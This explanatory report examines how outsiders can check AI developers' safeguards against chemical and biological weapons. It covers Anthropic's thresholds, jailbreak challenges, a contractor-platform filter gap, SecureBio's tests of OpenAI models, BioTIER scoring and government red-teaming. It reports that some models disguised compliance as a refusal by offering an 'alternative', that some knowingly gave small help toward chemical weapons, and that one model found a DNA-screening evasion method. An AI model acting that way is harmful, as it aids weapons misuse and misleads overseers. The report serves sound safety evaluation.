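Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes two levels of capability, CB-1 and CB-2. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could do the work of rare experts, whose scarcity Anthropic regards as the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. The company judged, "with some uncertainty", that its new model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

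Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, whose filters block some tasks in fields such as biology and computer security. Mythos 5.1 is only for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, and approved life scientists get it with looser biological safeguards. Someone with an ordinary account can therefore test Fable's filters but can't see what the model would do without them.

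Anthropic also plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, covering all its models and their safeguards together. The first, *Risk Report* (2026), came out in February, when Claude Opus 4.6 was the company's most capable model. Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible" and the risk from novel weapons low, but with "substantial uncertainty".

For known weapons, Anthropic relied on real-time filters, red-teaming of those filters, manual vetting of users exempt from them, and controls against model theft. For novel weapons, the only current protection it listed was continued monitoring of its models' capabilities. The rating for novel weapons therefore depended heavily on the capability evaluations being right, although the filters for known weapons would presumably have blocked some of the same requests.

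### The 2025 test of chemical filters

Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), published in redacted form, explains the reasoning. Anthropic expected that an amateur would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and would need a "universal jailbreak" to get them. This is a method of getting past the safeguards that works on most questions in a field and still produces detailed, accurate answers. The company therefore aimed to make universal jailbreaks hard to find and to fix them quickly. It acknowledged that its protection was weaker against people who needed only a little help, or who pursued kinds of weapon it had not focused on.

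Some of the evidence in the 2025 document is about chemistry. Anthropic ran a public challenge in which red-teamers tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the filters on the first question, only four succeeded on all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Like the curves in Clymer and colleagues' design, these figures measure effort as well as success.

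Anthropic also scored the answers by counting details that appeared often in responses from a helpful-only model. Successful jailbreaks averaged 4.8 over the eight questions, and the helpful-only model averaged 7.0. Anthropic wrote that the helpful-only score was "consistently much higher", but on one question the jailbreaks scored 4.8 and the helpful-only model only 4.4. Anthropic also noted that participants usually moved on once they reached the passing score. The missing detail may therefore be due as much to the rules of the challenge as to the strength of the filters.

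The biggest limitation is that the challenge used earlier filters, not the ones Anthropic deployed. Anthropic warned that the deployed filters might be less robust because they were smaller and meant to raise fewer false alarms. Its staff and outside partners had also tested candidates for release and found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks. Anthropic said it had a fix for each.

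Anthropic has since changed its biological filters again. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company consulted internal and external experts, then retrained the filter to block fewer harmless requests. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use biology. A toxicologist might welcome the change, but an evaluator would want to know how many harmful requests the filter misses.

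Anthropic has also found weaknesses in a separate layer of protection, the model's own training to refuse. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), the company's new testing showed that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 sometimes knowingly gave small amounts of help toward chemical weapons in certain tests where they operated a computer. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. That result covers many kinds of harm, so the rate for chemistry alone could be higher or lower. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing unflattering results, but outsiders have to take its word that the help with chemical weapons was small.

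### A change in the CB-2 threshold

The meaning of "novel weapons capability" changed between the February risk report and the September system card. Anthropic (2026) recorded the revision in its log of policy changes on 26 May, saying it was made "to better track the threat model of concern". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" the relevant misusers, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise.

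This matters because Anthropic's view of its models has changed too. In February it said Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make novel weapons. In its August risk report, according to The Next Web, it accepted that its models might give significant uplift to the relevant misusers, but said they did not meet the new threshold. The models might have met the old one, but a reader comparing only the conclusions would see "below the threshold" both times and could easily miss this.

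The new wording is defensible. The old phrase, "significantly help", is vague and might already cover a good search engine. If a lack of expertise prevents most groups from developing novel weapons, a model that replaces that expertise would be much more dangerous than one that saves experts some time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Mowshowitz calls this a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only this one. For example, a model might greatly speed up an existing team of weapons scientists without replacing any of them. Mowshowitz also argues that a company should need very strong reasons to loosen a rule, especially when a model may be about to break it.

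### Three experts on chemical weapons

In September 2026, a group of outside reviewers assessed Anthropic's CB-2 finding for Mythos 5.1 using only public evidence. They agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold. Their agreement shows that the conclusion is plausible given what Anthropic published, but they could not check the underlying results. The finding concerned the model's capability, so their agreement is not evidence that Fable's filters work.

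One of the reviewers' concerns was that Anthropic based most of its judgement on sessions with a small number of people. In these sessions, experts and non-experts probed the model and found that it lacked strategic judgement, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three gave feedback on how much the model could help with chemical weapons and how feasible its suggestions were.

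Having more experts test a model makes it less likely that all of them will miss a danger. Suppose a model could replace a weapons expert, but each expert who tests it has only a 50% chance of noticing. If they work independently, three experts will all miss the danger one time in eight (0.5³), while ten will all miss it about one time in a thousand (0.5¹⁰). This calculation is simplified, since real experts discuss a model's answers with each other, and three excellent experts may be better than ten mediocre ones. But chemistry is a broad field, and three people are unlikely to know all the parts of it that matter for weapons.

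Anthropic's assessment of chemical risk also relies more on expert opinion than its assessment of biological risk does. Its system card lists human-run evaluations for both, but automated evaluations only for biological risk. The two automated tests for CB-2 concern RNA design and the protein shells of a virus used in gene therapy. Anthropic also says Mythos 5.1 leads on most of its internal and partner benchmarks in the life sciences, including organic chemistry. Skill in organic chemistry is a good reason to want more than three expert opinions, although it is not the same as expertise in weapons.

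The reviewers also suspected that the RNA test had underestimated the model. Human participants could spend up to two or three hours on the task. The model had a graphics processor, up to two hours of software tool use, and up to one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. At public prices for Fable 5.1, those tokens cost $50, while the reviewers put a suitable scientist's pay at $150 to $250 an hour. They estimated that people had received two to ten times the model's resources.

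The prices alone give a ratio between 6 ($300 ÷ $50) and 15 ($750 ÷ $50), so the reviewers presumably allowed for the processor's cost or for people who finished early. Cost is a rough way to compare a person with a model. A more direct way to test whether the limit mattered, which the reviewers recommended, is to give the model a larger budget and see whether its score rises.

The reviewers were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. For other risks, including the model's ability to act autonomously, Anthropic had given outsiders a nearly final version to examine. METR, for example, tested the model for the section on automated AI research. Anthropic says in the system card that outside evaluators test versions with and without refusal training, and that their results inform its decisions. Outsiders may therefore have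 tested the model for chemical risks, but Anthropic disclosed no such test, so readers can't evaluate it.

### Reviewers with private evidence

The reviewers wanted at least one outside assessor to see all the non-public data behind the CB-2 decision, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. They said a report by the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio on a recent Anthropic risk report describes how this could work. They wanted similar assessments for every major model release.

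SecureBio knows Anthropic's methods well. Anthropic consulted it on the threat models behind the 2025 safeguards. According to *SecureBio*, a page of third-party notes on Anthropic's evaluations, the nonprofit also helped develop several automated tests for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. An evaluator that helped build a test can interpret the results better than most, but may be slower to notice that the test measures the wrong thing. SecureBio refuses funding that depends on its results, which removes a financial conflict of interest but not the one that comes from helping to build the tests. The tests in those notes are also mostly about viruses and DNA, so experience with them would be of limited use in judging a claim about chemical weapons.

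METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examines a different part of the February risk report, where Anthropic concluded that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. Anthropic gave METR non-public material for the review, and METR found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. The review shows that an outsider can accept a company's confidential material and still publicly reject its argument, though it does not show that the risk was high or that the weapons sections had the same weakness.

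Anthropic has made such reviews somewhat easier to arrange. In April 2026 it authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, to request outside reviews of risk reports. The trust can also approve or reject the reviewers Anthropic selects. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, covers the choice of reviewers, the timing of reviews, reviewers' access, and what a review should contain. But the trust had not requested a review of the August report, and Mowshowitz thought it should at least do so next time.

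Outside review is especially valuable when Anthropic removes text from the public version of a document. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said that the full version contained proprietary information, information that could help misusers, and preliminary analyses that it was still refining. In a February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it redacted text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. It said that technical employees and an internal team assigned to challenge such reports could read the redacted text, and that it would share the text with some external reviewers.

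The danger of misuse is the strongest of these reasons. A list of chemical questions that a filter fails to block would be very useful to someone who wanted to cause harm. But this reason doesn't apply to everything an outsider might want. Anthropic's figures from the public challenge, such as 339 people, four complete successes and an average of 50 hours, show how well a filter performed without revealing how anyone got past it. Commercial sensitivity is harder to judge from outside, because the company judges the public benefit of a disclosure and also bears its commercial cost. Leaving out preliminary analyses can prevent confusion, but it can also hide early signs of a problem.

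A redaction in Anthropic's August risk report shows how much room for judgement there is in deciding what to withhold. Anthropic had its model Mythos 5 review a draft of the section on misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions), with access to internal messages and documents, and published the review. According to The Next Web, one criticism was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The incident did not concern chemistry, and a company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but without the review, outsiders would have had little reason to suspect that the missing text was so important.

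### Eleven months of contractor chats

Anthropic's August report also disclosed that its filters against biological weapons had not run on any chats with the outside contractors it pays to talk to its models and rate the answers for training and testing. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic introduced the stronger safeguards, until April 2026. Tests of its public products could not have found it. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which took the figures from the report.

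The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so Anthropic kept no record of chats the filters would have flagged, and nobody reviewed them. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic said that many of these vendors could not reliably screen out even the less skilled misusers covered by CB-1. It added that before April 2026, someone planning misuse could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example as a red-teamer.

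To find out whether anyone had misused the access, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had written for harmful biological content. The search flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, about one for every 111,000 exchanges. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same systems, produced 757 of these. Of the other 440, 378 came from red-teaming and 62 did not. Staff read all 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

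The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence has weak points. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, even though Anthropic's own account suggests that a misuser could have gained access as a red-teamer. If 35 of the 378 had been worrying, a random sample of 30 would still have included none about one time in 20. The search's reliability also depended on how often Sonnet 5 missed harmful material, and a person who knew the subject well could have asked for help in innocent-sounding terms.

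The fact that conversations were short is also only partly reassuring. In 2025 Anthropic expected a misuser to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and a contractor could have gathered these in many short chats. The 50,000 people averaged about 2,660 exchanges each. The review looked for biological content, so it provides little evidence about whether anyone asked for help with chemical weapons.

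Anthropic's filters worked on its public product, but the company had failed to apply them to one other route to its models. An outsider testing Claude through an ordinary account would not have found this gap, even with more time, harder questions or better chemists. A white-box examination of the filters could also have missed it, since the filters themselves were not faulty. An evaluator would have needed a list of every route to the models and some evidence that the filters ran on each.

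Normal monitoring records would not have revealed the problem directly, because a platform would also have no flagged chats if nobody asked anything dangerous. Someone who knew that the platform was used by red-teamers, whose job was to write dangerous requests, might have found the lack of flags suspicious.

The published documents would have given outsiders the wrong impression of who was exempt from the filters. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it manually vetted exempt users and considered it unlikely that anyone would exploit the exemptions. Its February 2026 report listed manual vetting again. This may have been true of the exemptions Anthropic knew about, but tens of thousands of contractors had one it didn't know about. In August, Anthropic admitted that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now says the risk in February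 was low, not very low. The correction appears to apply to the rating for known weapons, because Anthropic had already rated the risk from novel weapons as low.

In April 2026, a tip from an outsider who was not a tester alerted Anthropic to a related failure. The company confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that gives software direct access to its models. For about two weeks, this route gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. The company contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. People who work for a vendor or its contractors may be able to report problems that formal evaluators lack the access to find, if they have someone to tell.

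Anthropic said that finding the gap made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about. That inference is sensible and applies at least as strongly to companies that have never looked. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Mowshowitz viewed Anthropic moderately positively, assuming it had not left out the worst. If readers punish only companies that disclose failures, other developers will have less reason to look for similar gaps.

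### Five biology cases and the ones nobody counted

Anthropic also publishes examples of misuse it has caught. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In *Anthropic report*, the physician Gounder (2026) describes five biological cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development, and stresses that Anthropic blocked these uses voluntarily.

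The cases show that account monitoring can detect some activity that filters let through. The scientists used older or less capable models than Fable and Mythos. WDBO, an American radio station, reported that Anthropic had given its older models less strict safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices, because it believed those models could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. The scientists were not the novices these filters were mainly designed to stop.

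Anthropic acknowledged in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that it did not know whether anyone meant to use the research to make a weapon. The same work could lead to better vaccines or a more dangerous pathogen. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who once oversaw a government review of biosecurity, read the threat report before publication and told the newspaper that it supported concerns about covert misuse of AI. Her opinion adds some outside expertise, but reading a company's account is a much weaker check than examining the chats.

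Five cases also reveal almost nothing about how many Anthropic missed. If monitoring catches a share *r* of serious cases, the expected total is

*total cases = cases caught ÷ r*

If *r*, the share of cases Anthropic catches, is 90%, five caught cases imply five or six in total. At 10% they imply 50, and at 1% they imply 500. Anthropic can't calculate *r* from its own records. The five are also only some of the cases it caught, since the company chose the most notable and novel examples across all kinds of misuse. More cases in the next report could mean more misuse, better monitoring or a different choice of examples.

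Only one case in the threat report, an attempt to copy a model's abilities, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. Those models' stronger safeguards may have deterred misusers or stopped them early, or monitoring may have missed them. For the first few months of the period, Anthropic also kept no record of contractors' chats that its biological filters would have flagged.

The threat report provides even less evidence about chemical misuse. Anthropic groups its cases into seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but chemical weapons is not one of them. The company may have found no chemical case worth including, or it may have found one and kept it private. It may also monitor chemistry less closely than biology.

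## SecureBio's tests of OpenAI models before and after release

OpenAI's system cards give biological and chemical risk a single rating. SecureBio, an outside organization, tested several OpenAI models before release, in some cases with safeguards removed, and published its own reports. The tests it reported for these models all concern biology, so they check the rating only for biological risk, not chemical risk.

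### One rating for two kinds of weapon

The rating follows OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on when a model's capabilities call for extra safeguards. According to the definition quoted by the technology site BGR, a "High" model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating "biological or chemical threats".

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, published in June 2025, said the company expected upcoming models to reach this level. A month later, its *ChatGPT agent System Card* applied the rating to an agent that can browse the web and run code. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated GPT-5 as High in August, but described the threshold as helping a novice to create "severe biological harm". This description no longer included chemical weapons, although they remained in the category's name.

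OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in that family as High and says the company's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the associated risks". The statement combines the claims that the safeguards work and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI released its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, on 17 November. Both are rated High for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). The subheadings under "Biological and Chemical Capabilities" in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) list evaluations of High and Critical biological capabilities but none of chemical capabilities. The biological evaluations may include some chemistry. For example, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exploratory test with tasks on molecular properties,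 though the test measures how inventive the model is in computational biology.

The same pattern appears in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research. OpenAI evaluated medicinal chemistry as one of the model's benefits, but the eight tests it lists under "Biological and Chemical" risk cover topics such as virology, proteins and laboratory protocols.

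OpenAI also tests how well its models resist jailbreaks. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, was much more robust than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a fixed set of jailbreak prompts covering biological, violence and cybersecurity risks, with no separate chemical category. OpenAI ran the prompts without its production filters, so the scores measure only the model's trained refusals. The company says only that the filters make jailbreaks "much more difficult" in that passage.

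OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more when a user has been flagged as potentially high risk. This complicates outside testing, because a tester who sends hundreds of hazardous questions from one account might be flagged and would then be measuring a stricter product than a new user gets.

### Eight days with GPT-5.5

SecureBio had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block biological requests, but both versions still had their trained refusals. SecureBio could therefore observe the refusals separately from the filters, but could measure capability only on requests the models answered.

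It used four question-and-answer tests. The table shows the percentage scores for the later of the two versions, along with those SecureBio later published for GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5, pre-release | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical laboratory virology | 52.0 | about 54 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common laboratory methods | 56.2 | about 60 |
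| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Work on high-concern viruses | 64.7 | not in summary |
| World-Class Bio | Knowledge few specialists have | 53.2 | 68 |

GPT-5.5 scored near 50% on these tests, higher than every human expert who took them except one, who had answered only two questions on World-Class Bio. The comparison is approximate because experts often answered only some of the questions.

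GPT-5.5 refused almost no questions on these tests. Other models refused many, and SecureBio scored them only on the questions they answered. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the pathogen test but outscored GPT-5.5 on the rest. The few questions it answered may have been easier than average, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do if it stopped refusing.

Three biologists also spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the two versions. The models usually offered high-level advice and withheld practical details. SecureBio thought this would probably limit how much the models could help a novice, but that the advice might still help an experienced scientist plan.

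In every run of a planning task in protein design, the model said it would not help, but it often went on to suggest an "alternative" that met many of the criteria for the original request. A tester who counted only phrases such as "I can't help with that" would have given the model a perfect refusal score.

SecureBio said it could draw no clear conclusion about how accurately the released product would refuse, because it tested the model with the filters off. It also had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks, so it was uncertain whether the safeguards would hold against a highly motivated user. On several of the protein-design tasks, the model refused so often that SecureBio had too few answers to measure its ability. The assessment is strong evidence about GPT-5.5's knowledge, but weaker evidence about how well OpenAI's safeguards would protect that knowledge from misuse.

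### GPT-5.6 Sol, with and without its refusals

OpenAI gave SecureBio more access for the next major model. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes two versions of the model, both with the biological filters off. One was the version OpenAI expected to launch, and the other was "railfree", SecureBio's term for a helpful-only model. The published summary does not give the length of SecureBio's access.

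Testing only the launch version would have missed some of what the model could do. The launch version refused a task about evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The railfree version usually found a known method that worked against a commercial screening system, though SecureBio thought the method would be inconvenient to carry out.

The largest improvement was on World-Class Bio, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points more than GPT-5.5. That puts GPT-5.5 at about 59%, roughly six points above the 53.2% SecureBio measured on the pre-release version in April. OpenAI may have changed the model before release, or SecureBio may have changed how it ran or scored the test.

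After OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations in June, SecureBio evaluated the model's safeguards with its own benchmark, BioTIER. The model answered 99% of harmless requests and refused 66% of high-risk ones, compared with over 90% for the best models. Readers need figures like the 66% refusal rate to question OpenAI's claim that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, since the wording alone provides nothing comparable. That rate doesn't refute the claim, though, because account monitoring might catch people whom the model answers, and OpenAI may consider some of the requests acceptable.

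### A problem OpenAI fixed before release

The newest assessment shows that outside testing can change a product before its release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the nonprofit got access on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. With the filters off, an early version of the model refused 2.1% of requests on a newer DNA-screening task, while earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and the one without filters refused every request. SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public release.

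Versions with the full production safeguards had refused the task throughout, so an outsider with an ordinary account would not have noticed the weak layer. That layer still mattered because someone might bypass the filters, or OpenAI might turn them off for trusted users. Filters can also be off by mistake, as had already happened on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

A perfect score on the second attempt is weaker evidence than it would have been on the first, because OpenAI knew by then which task its model had failed. The company might have fixed that behaviour without making the model more cautious about related requests. New tasks would be a better test of the fix.

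### Rules for an independent tester

SecureBio follows AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for outside assessments, and adds some practices of its own. SecureBio helped write AEF-1, and in its report on GPT-6.2 Astra it reviews its own work against the standard. Readers can check such a review against the published methods, but it is still a self-assessment.

SecureBio refuses funding tied to its results, which removes one reason to go easy on a model. It takes money from some companies to cover the cost of testing, declines it in other cases, and discloses which applies. However, an evaluator may also go easy on a model in the hope of future business. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *SecureBio AI* that the nonprofit licenses its tests to several leading developers. It has also supplied them with training data and lists of dangerous biological topics, which were used to design several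 models. This creates the same kind of overlap between training material and test as Scale's data business does for DualChem.

A vendor could give testers only a version of the model that performs well, so SecureBio asks for two versions, one close to the final product and one without filters or refusal training. It then discloses which of them it received. If its access was too limited to support a judgement, it says so publicly, as it did for parts of the GPT-5.5 assessment.

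A company that summarises an outside test can leave out the worrying results. SecureBio chooses its own methods, writes its own interpretation and, where public disclosure is appropriate, publishes a report or statement alongside the company's, so that readers can compare the two.

Developers see the report before publication but cannot remove results to hide poor performance. Without this rule, the public record would contain mainly the tests that went well, and readers could not tell how many had gone badly.

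Developers may, however, point out confidential business information so that SecureBio can redact it. This is reasonable because an evaluator with deep access will learn about unreleased products and how filters are designed. But the same information can be both confidential and embarrassing to the developer. Suppose a filter misses many harmful requests because the developer runs a cheaper version of it at busy times. SecureBio could publish the miss rate, but if the reason were redacted as confidential, readers would not know that protection was weaker at those times.

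SecureBio states whether a redaction materially affects its conclusions, so readers at least know when something important is missing, though not what. Its published practices don't define confidential business information or specify who decides if SecureBio and the developer disagree. They also set no deadline for the developer's review, so a slow reply could delay an unwelcome report until after the model's release.

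SecureBio keeps some tasks private as a holdout set and regularly compares models' scores on these with their scores on the tasks it shares. If a model scores 80% on the shared tasks and 60% on equally hard private ones, it has probably seen the shared tasks or very similar ones. SecureBio also puts "canary strings" in its test files. These unusual sequences of characters make a leaked file easier to find.

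SecureBio reports only overall scores, withholds solutions to its private tests and forbids companies to train on any of the material, because a developer that knew exactly which requests its model had wrongly answered could train it to refuse those and little else. These restrictions mean that outsiders can't dispute individual questions, as they can with a public benchmark, and that the developer learns less about what to fix. In practice SecureBio has to share more than overall scores, because OpenAI could hardly have repaired GPT-6.2 Astra without knowing what kind of task had gone wrong.

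These rules make a biased report less likely, but they do not expand what the test covers, so an evaluator could follow all of them and still report nothing about nerve agents.

### How BioTIER sorts and scores requests

BioTIER covers both ways a safeguard can fail. In Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, the SecureBio team describes 542 requests written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Each request passed three rounds of expert review. The team sorted them into three sets:

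- *Catastrophe Avoidance* has 249 requests on the most dangerous topics, which a model should refuse for all general users.
- *Biomedical DURC* (dual-use research of concern) has 149 requests about legitimate but exploitable research. A model should refuse these for the general public but may answer verified researchers.
- *Related Biology* has 144 requests that a model should always answer. Many are harmless questions close to a dangerous topic, such as basic facts about biosafety.

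The first two sets produce a safety score and the third a usefulness score. The team puts each request to a model ten times, so the scores are

*safety = refusals ÷ (398 × 10)*

*usefulness = answers ÷ (144 × 10)*

A model that refuses everything scores 100% for safety but 0% for usefulness, whereas on SOSBench it would get a perfect score. Three small language models from different companies vote on whether each reply contains what the user asked for. A reply that gives a warning and then the information counts as an answer. Refusals include replies that give general background instead of the information, requests blocked by a filter, and empty replies with no visible reasoning. Counting those empty replies as refusals means that some technical failures could make a model look safer than it is.

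The scoring is deliberately simple and does not measure whether an answer is correct. Marshall and colleagues say the safety score puts a bound on access to information and does not measure uplift, meaning how much an answer would help someone cause harm.

Combining two levels of danger in one score also hides how often a model refuses the most dangerous requests. If GPT-5.6 Sol's 66% covers all 398 requests, the model refused about 263 of them. Those could include all 249 requests in the most dangerous set and 14 of the 149 dual-use requests, or all the dual-use requests and only 114 (46%) of the most dangerous. Separate scores for the two sets would show the actual split.

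Across 52 models from ten developers, safety scores ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless requests, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3%. Its mistakes were mostly on questions near a dangerous topic, where the right answer is least obvious. The same theme, which the team does not name for safety reasons, accounted for 42% to 45% of the requests that each of the four safest models wrongly answered.

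SecureBio gives BioTIER to developers and verified researchers who apply for it. Reflection AI used it to test Beam and reported a safety score of 64.6%, the second highest of the 13 models it compared. That is well below the 88.9% refusal rate the company reported for harmful requests of all kinds, which did not show the weaker result in biology. Sharing the test allows such comparisons, but SecureBio then has to rely on its contracts and holdout sets to prevent or detect tuning models to the test.

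BioTIER comes closest to chemistry in its requests about toxins, which include small molecules as well as proteins. It mentions ricin, a plant poison that the Chemical Weapons Convention also covers. Toxins overlap with chemical weapons but exclude most of them, including nerve agents. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* lists chemical topics among its future plans.

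### Why a certificate goes out of date

SecureBio publishes BioTIER results in an online tracker and plans to update it as new models appear. A tracker is useful only if results change, and they do. On 2 July 2026 the team repeated the test on four models it had first tested in May, with the same requests and grading. These are the safety scores, as percentages:

| Model | May | July | Change in points |
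|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5 | 73.5 | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2 | 52.3 | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2 | 68.0 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9 | 95.0 | 0 |

Random variation in the replies can't explain the three large changes. With 3,980 replies in each run, it would normally move the difference between two runs by about two points at most. The team found that Gemini's change was likely due to a filter outside the model, which Google had apparently added or switched on. None of Gemini's refusals came from such a filter in May, but nearly all did in July.

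The reason for GPT-5.5's drop is less clear. OpenAI may have deliberately loosened a filter to reduce false alarms, changed the model, or made a mistake. The usefulness score does little to distinguish these explanations because GPT-5.5 already answered nearly all the harmless requests, which left the score almost no room to rise.

SecureBio says scores change "from one day to the next", but its published comparison is between runs several weeks apart. The comparison shows that the scores changed in that interval, but not whether they changed suddenly or gradually. SecureBio could be right, since a company can switch on a filter instantly. Four models are also too few to estimate how often safeguards change across the industry.

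Even so, the results are a serious problem for anyone who wants to certify a product once. In May, GPT-5.5 answered an average of about 131 of the 398 requests it should have refused. By July it answered about 190, or 45% more, but a certificate based on the May test would still have shown the old figure. One-time certification can also be unfair to the vendor. If an auditor had failed Gemini 3.1 Pro in May, the result would not have reflected Google's considerable improvements since then.

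The name on the certificate may not identify the product either. In August, OpenAI released an updated GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex and ChatGPT Work still used the July version under the same name. A buyer could not have told from a certificate for "GPT-5.6 Sol" which version the auditor had tested. OpenAI did distinguish the two by month in its system card, and said it had applied the same set of safeguards to the update. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes another update in October, two weeks after the company added those models to the GPT-6 Astra system card.

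A useful certificate would therefore need to list the version number, the test date, the product and the filters in use. It would also need an expiry date, or a condition that it lapses when the vendor changes the version, product or filters. That condition depends on the vendor reporting its changes, because a filter update may be invisible from outside. Regular retesting can reveal changes the vendor doesn't report. If a safeguard is equally likely to weaken on any day, the change would go undetected for six months on average with yearly tests, and for three or four days with weekly tests.

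Frequent testing is feasible when software can run and grade the tests, as with BioTIER. SecureBio's 22 hours of expert conversation would be much harder to repeat every week. A practical scheme might use automated tests to detect changes and experts to investigate them. For chemical misuse, automated testing would first require a chemical counterpart to BioTIER, with both harmless and dangerous requests.

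## Red-teaming by government institutes and by outsiders

SecureBio's BioTIER sends every model the same 542 requests, but someone determined to misuse a model would change approach after each refusal. Red-teamers do this with permission, so their results show how well a safeguard holds up against people who adapt. Britain's AI Security Institute and the American centre at NIST, now called CAISI, have had unusually deep access for this work. CAISI also advised on DualChem.

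### Agreements and access

The American centre and its British counterpart both test models by agreement with the developer. NIST announced the American centre's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in 2024. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, planned to work closely with the British body to suggest safety improvements to both companies. The agreements are voluntary, so a company can decline to submit a model.

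On 12 September 2025 both companies published accounts of the testing. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the British team began testing its safeguards against biological misuse in May and continued through the releases of ChatGPT agent in July and GPT-5 in August. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests by both governments of several versions of its filters, before and after release, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. The companies list similar kinds of access:

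| | OpenAI, to the British institute | Anthropic, to both institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Early versions of the safeguards | Yes | Yes |
| A model without its usual protections | Yes | Yes |
| Internal rules on what to block | Yes | Yes |
| Known weaknesses | Not mentioned | Yes |
| Live view of the safeguards | Reasoning of the monitoring models | Filter scores |
| Account bans | Switched off for testers | Not mentioned |

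The unprotected model gave Anthropic's testers a standard for judging how harmful an answer was. OpenAI points out that some of the failures the British team found would have been much harder for real attackers to find, because attackers have none of the advantages OpenAI gave its testers.

The British institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some led to engineering changes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to more training for its filters. Tests of the whole product also revealed configuration faults that let harmful material through unchecked, much like the gap Anthropic later found on its contractor platforms. Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after one discovery because a patch would have fixed only that instance.

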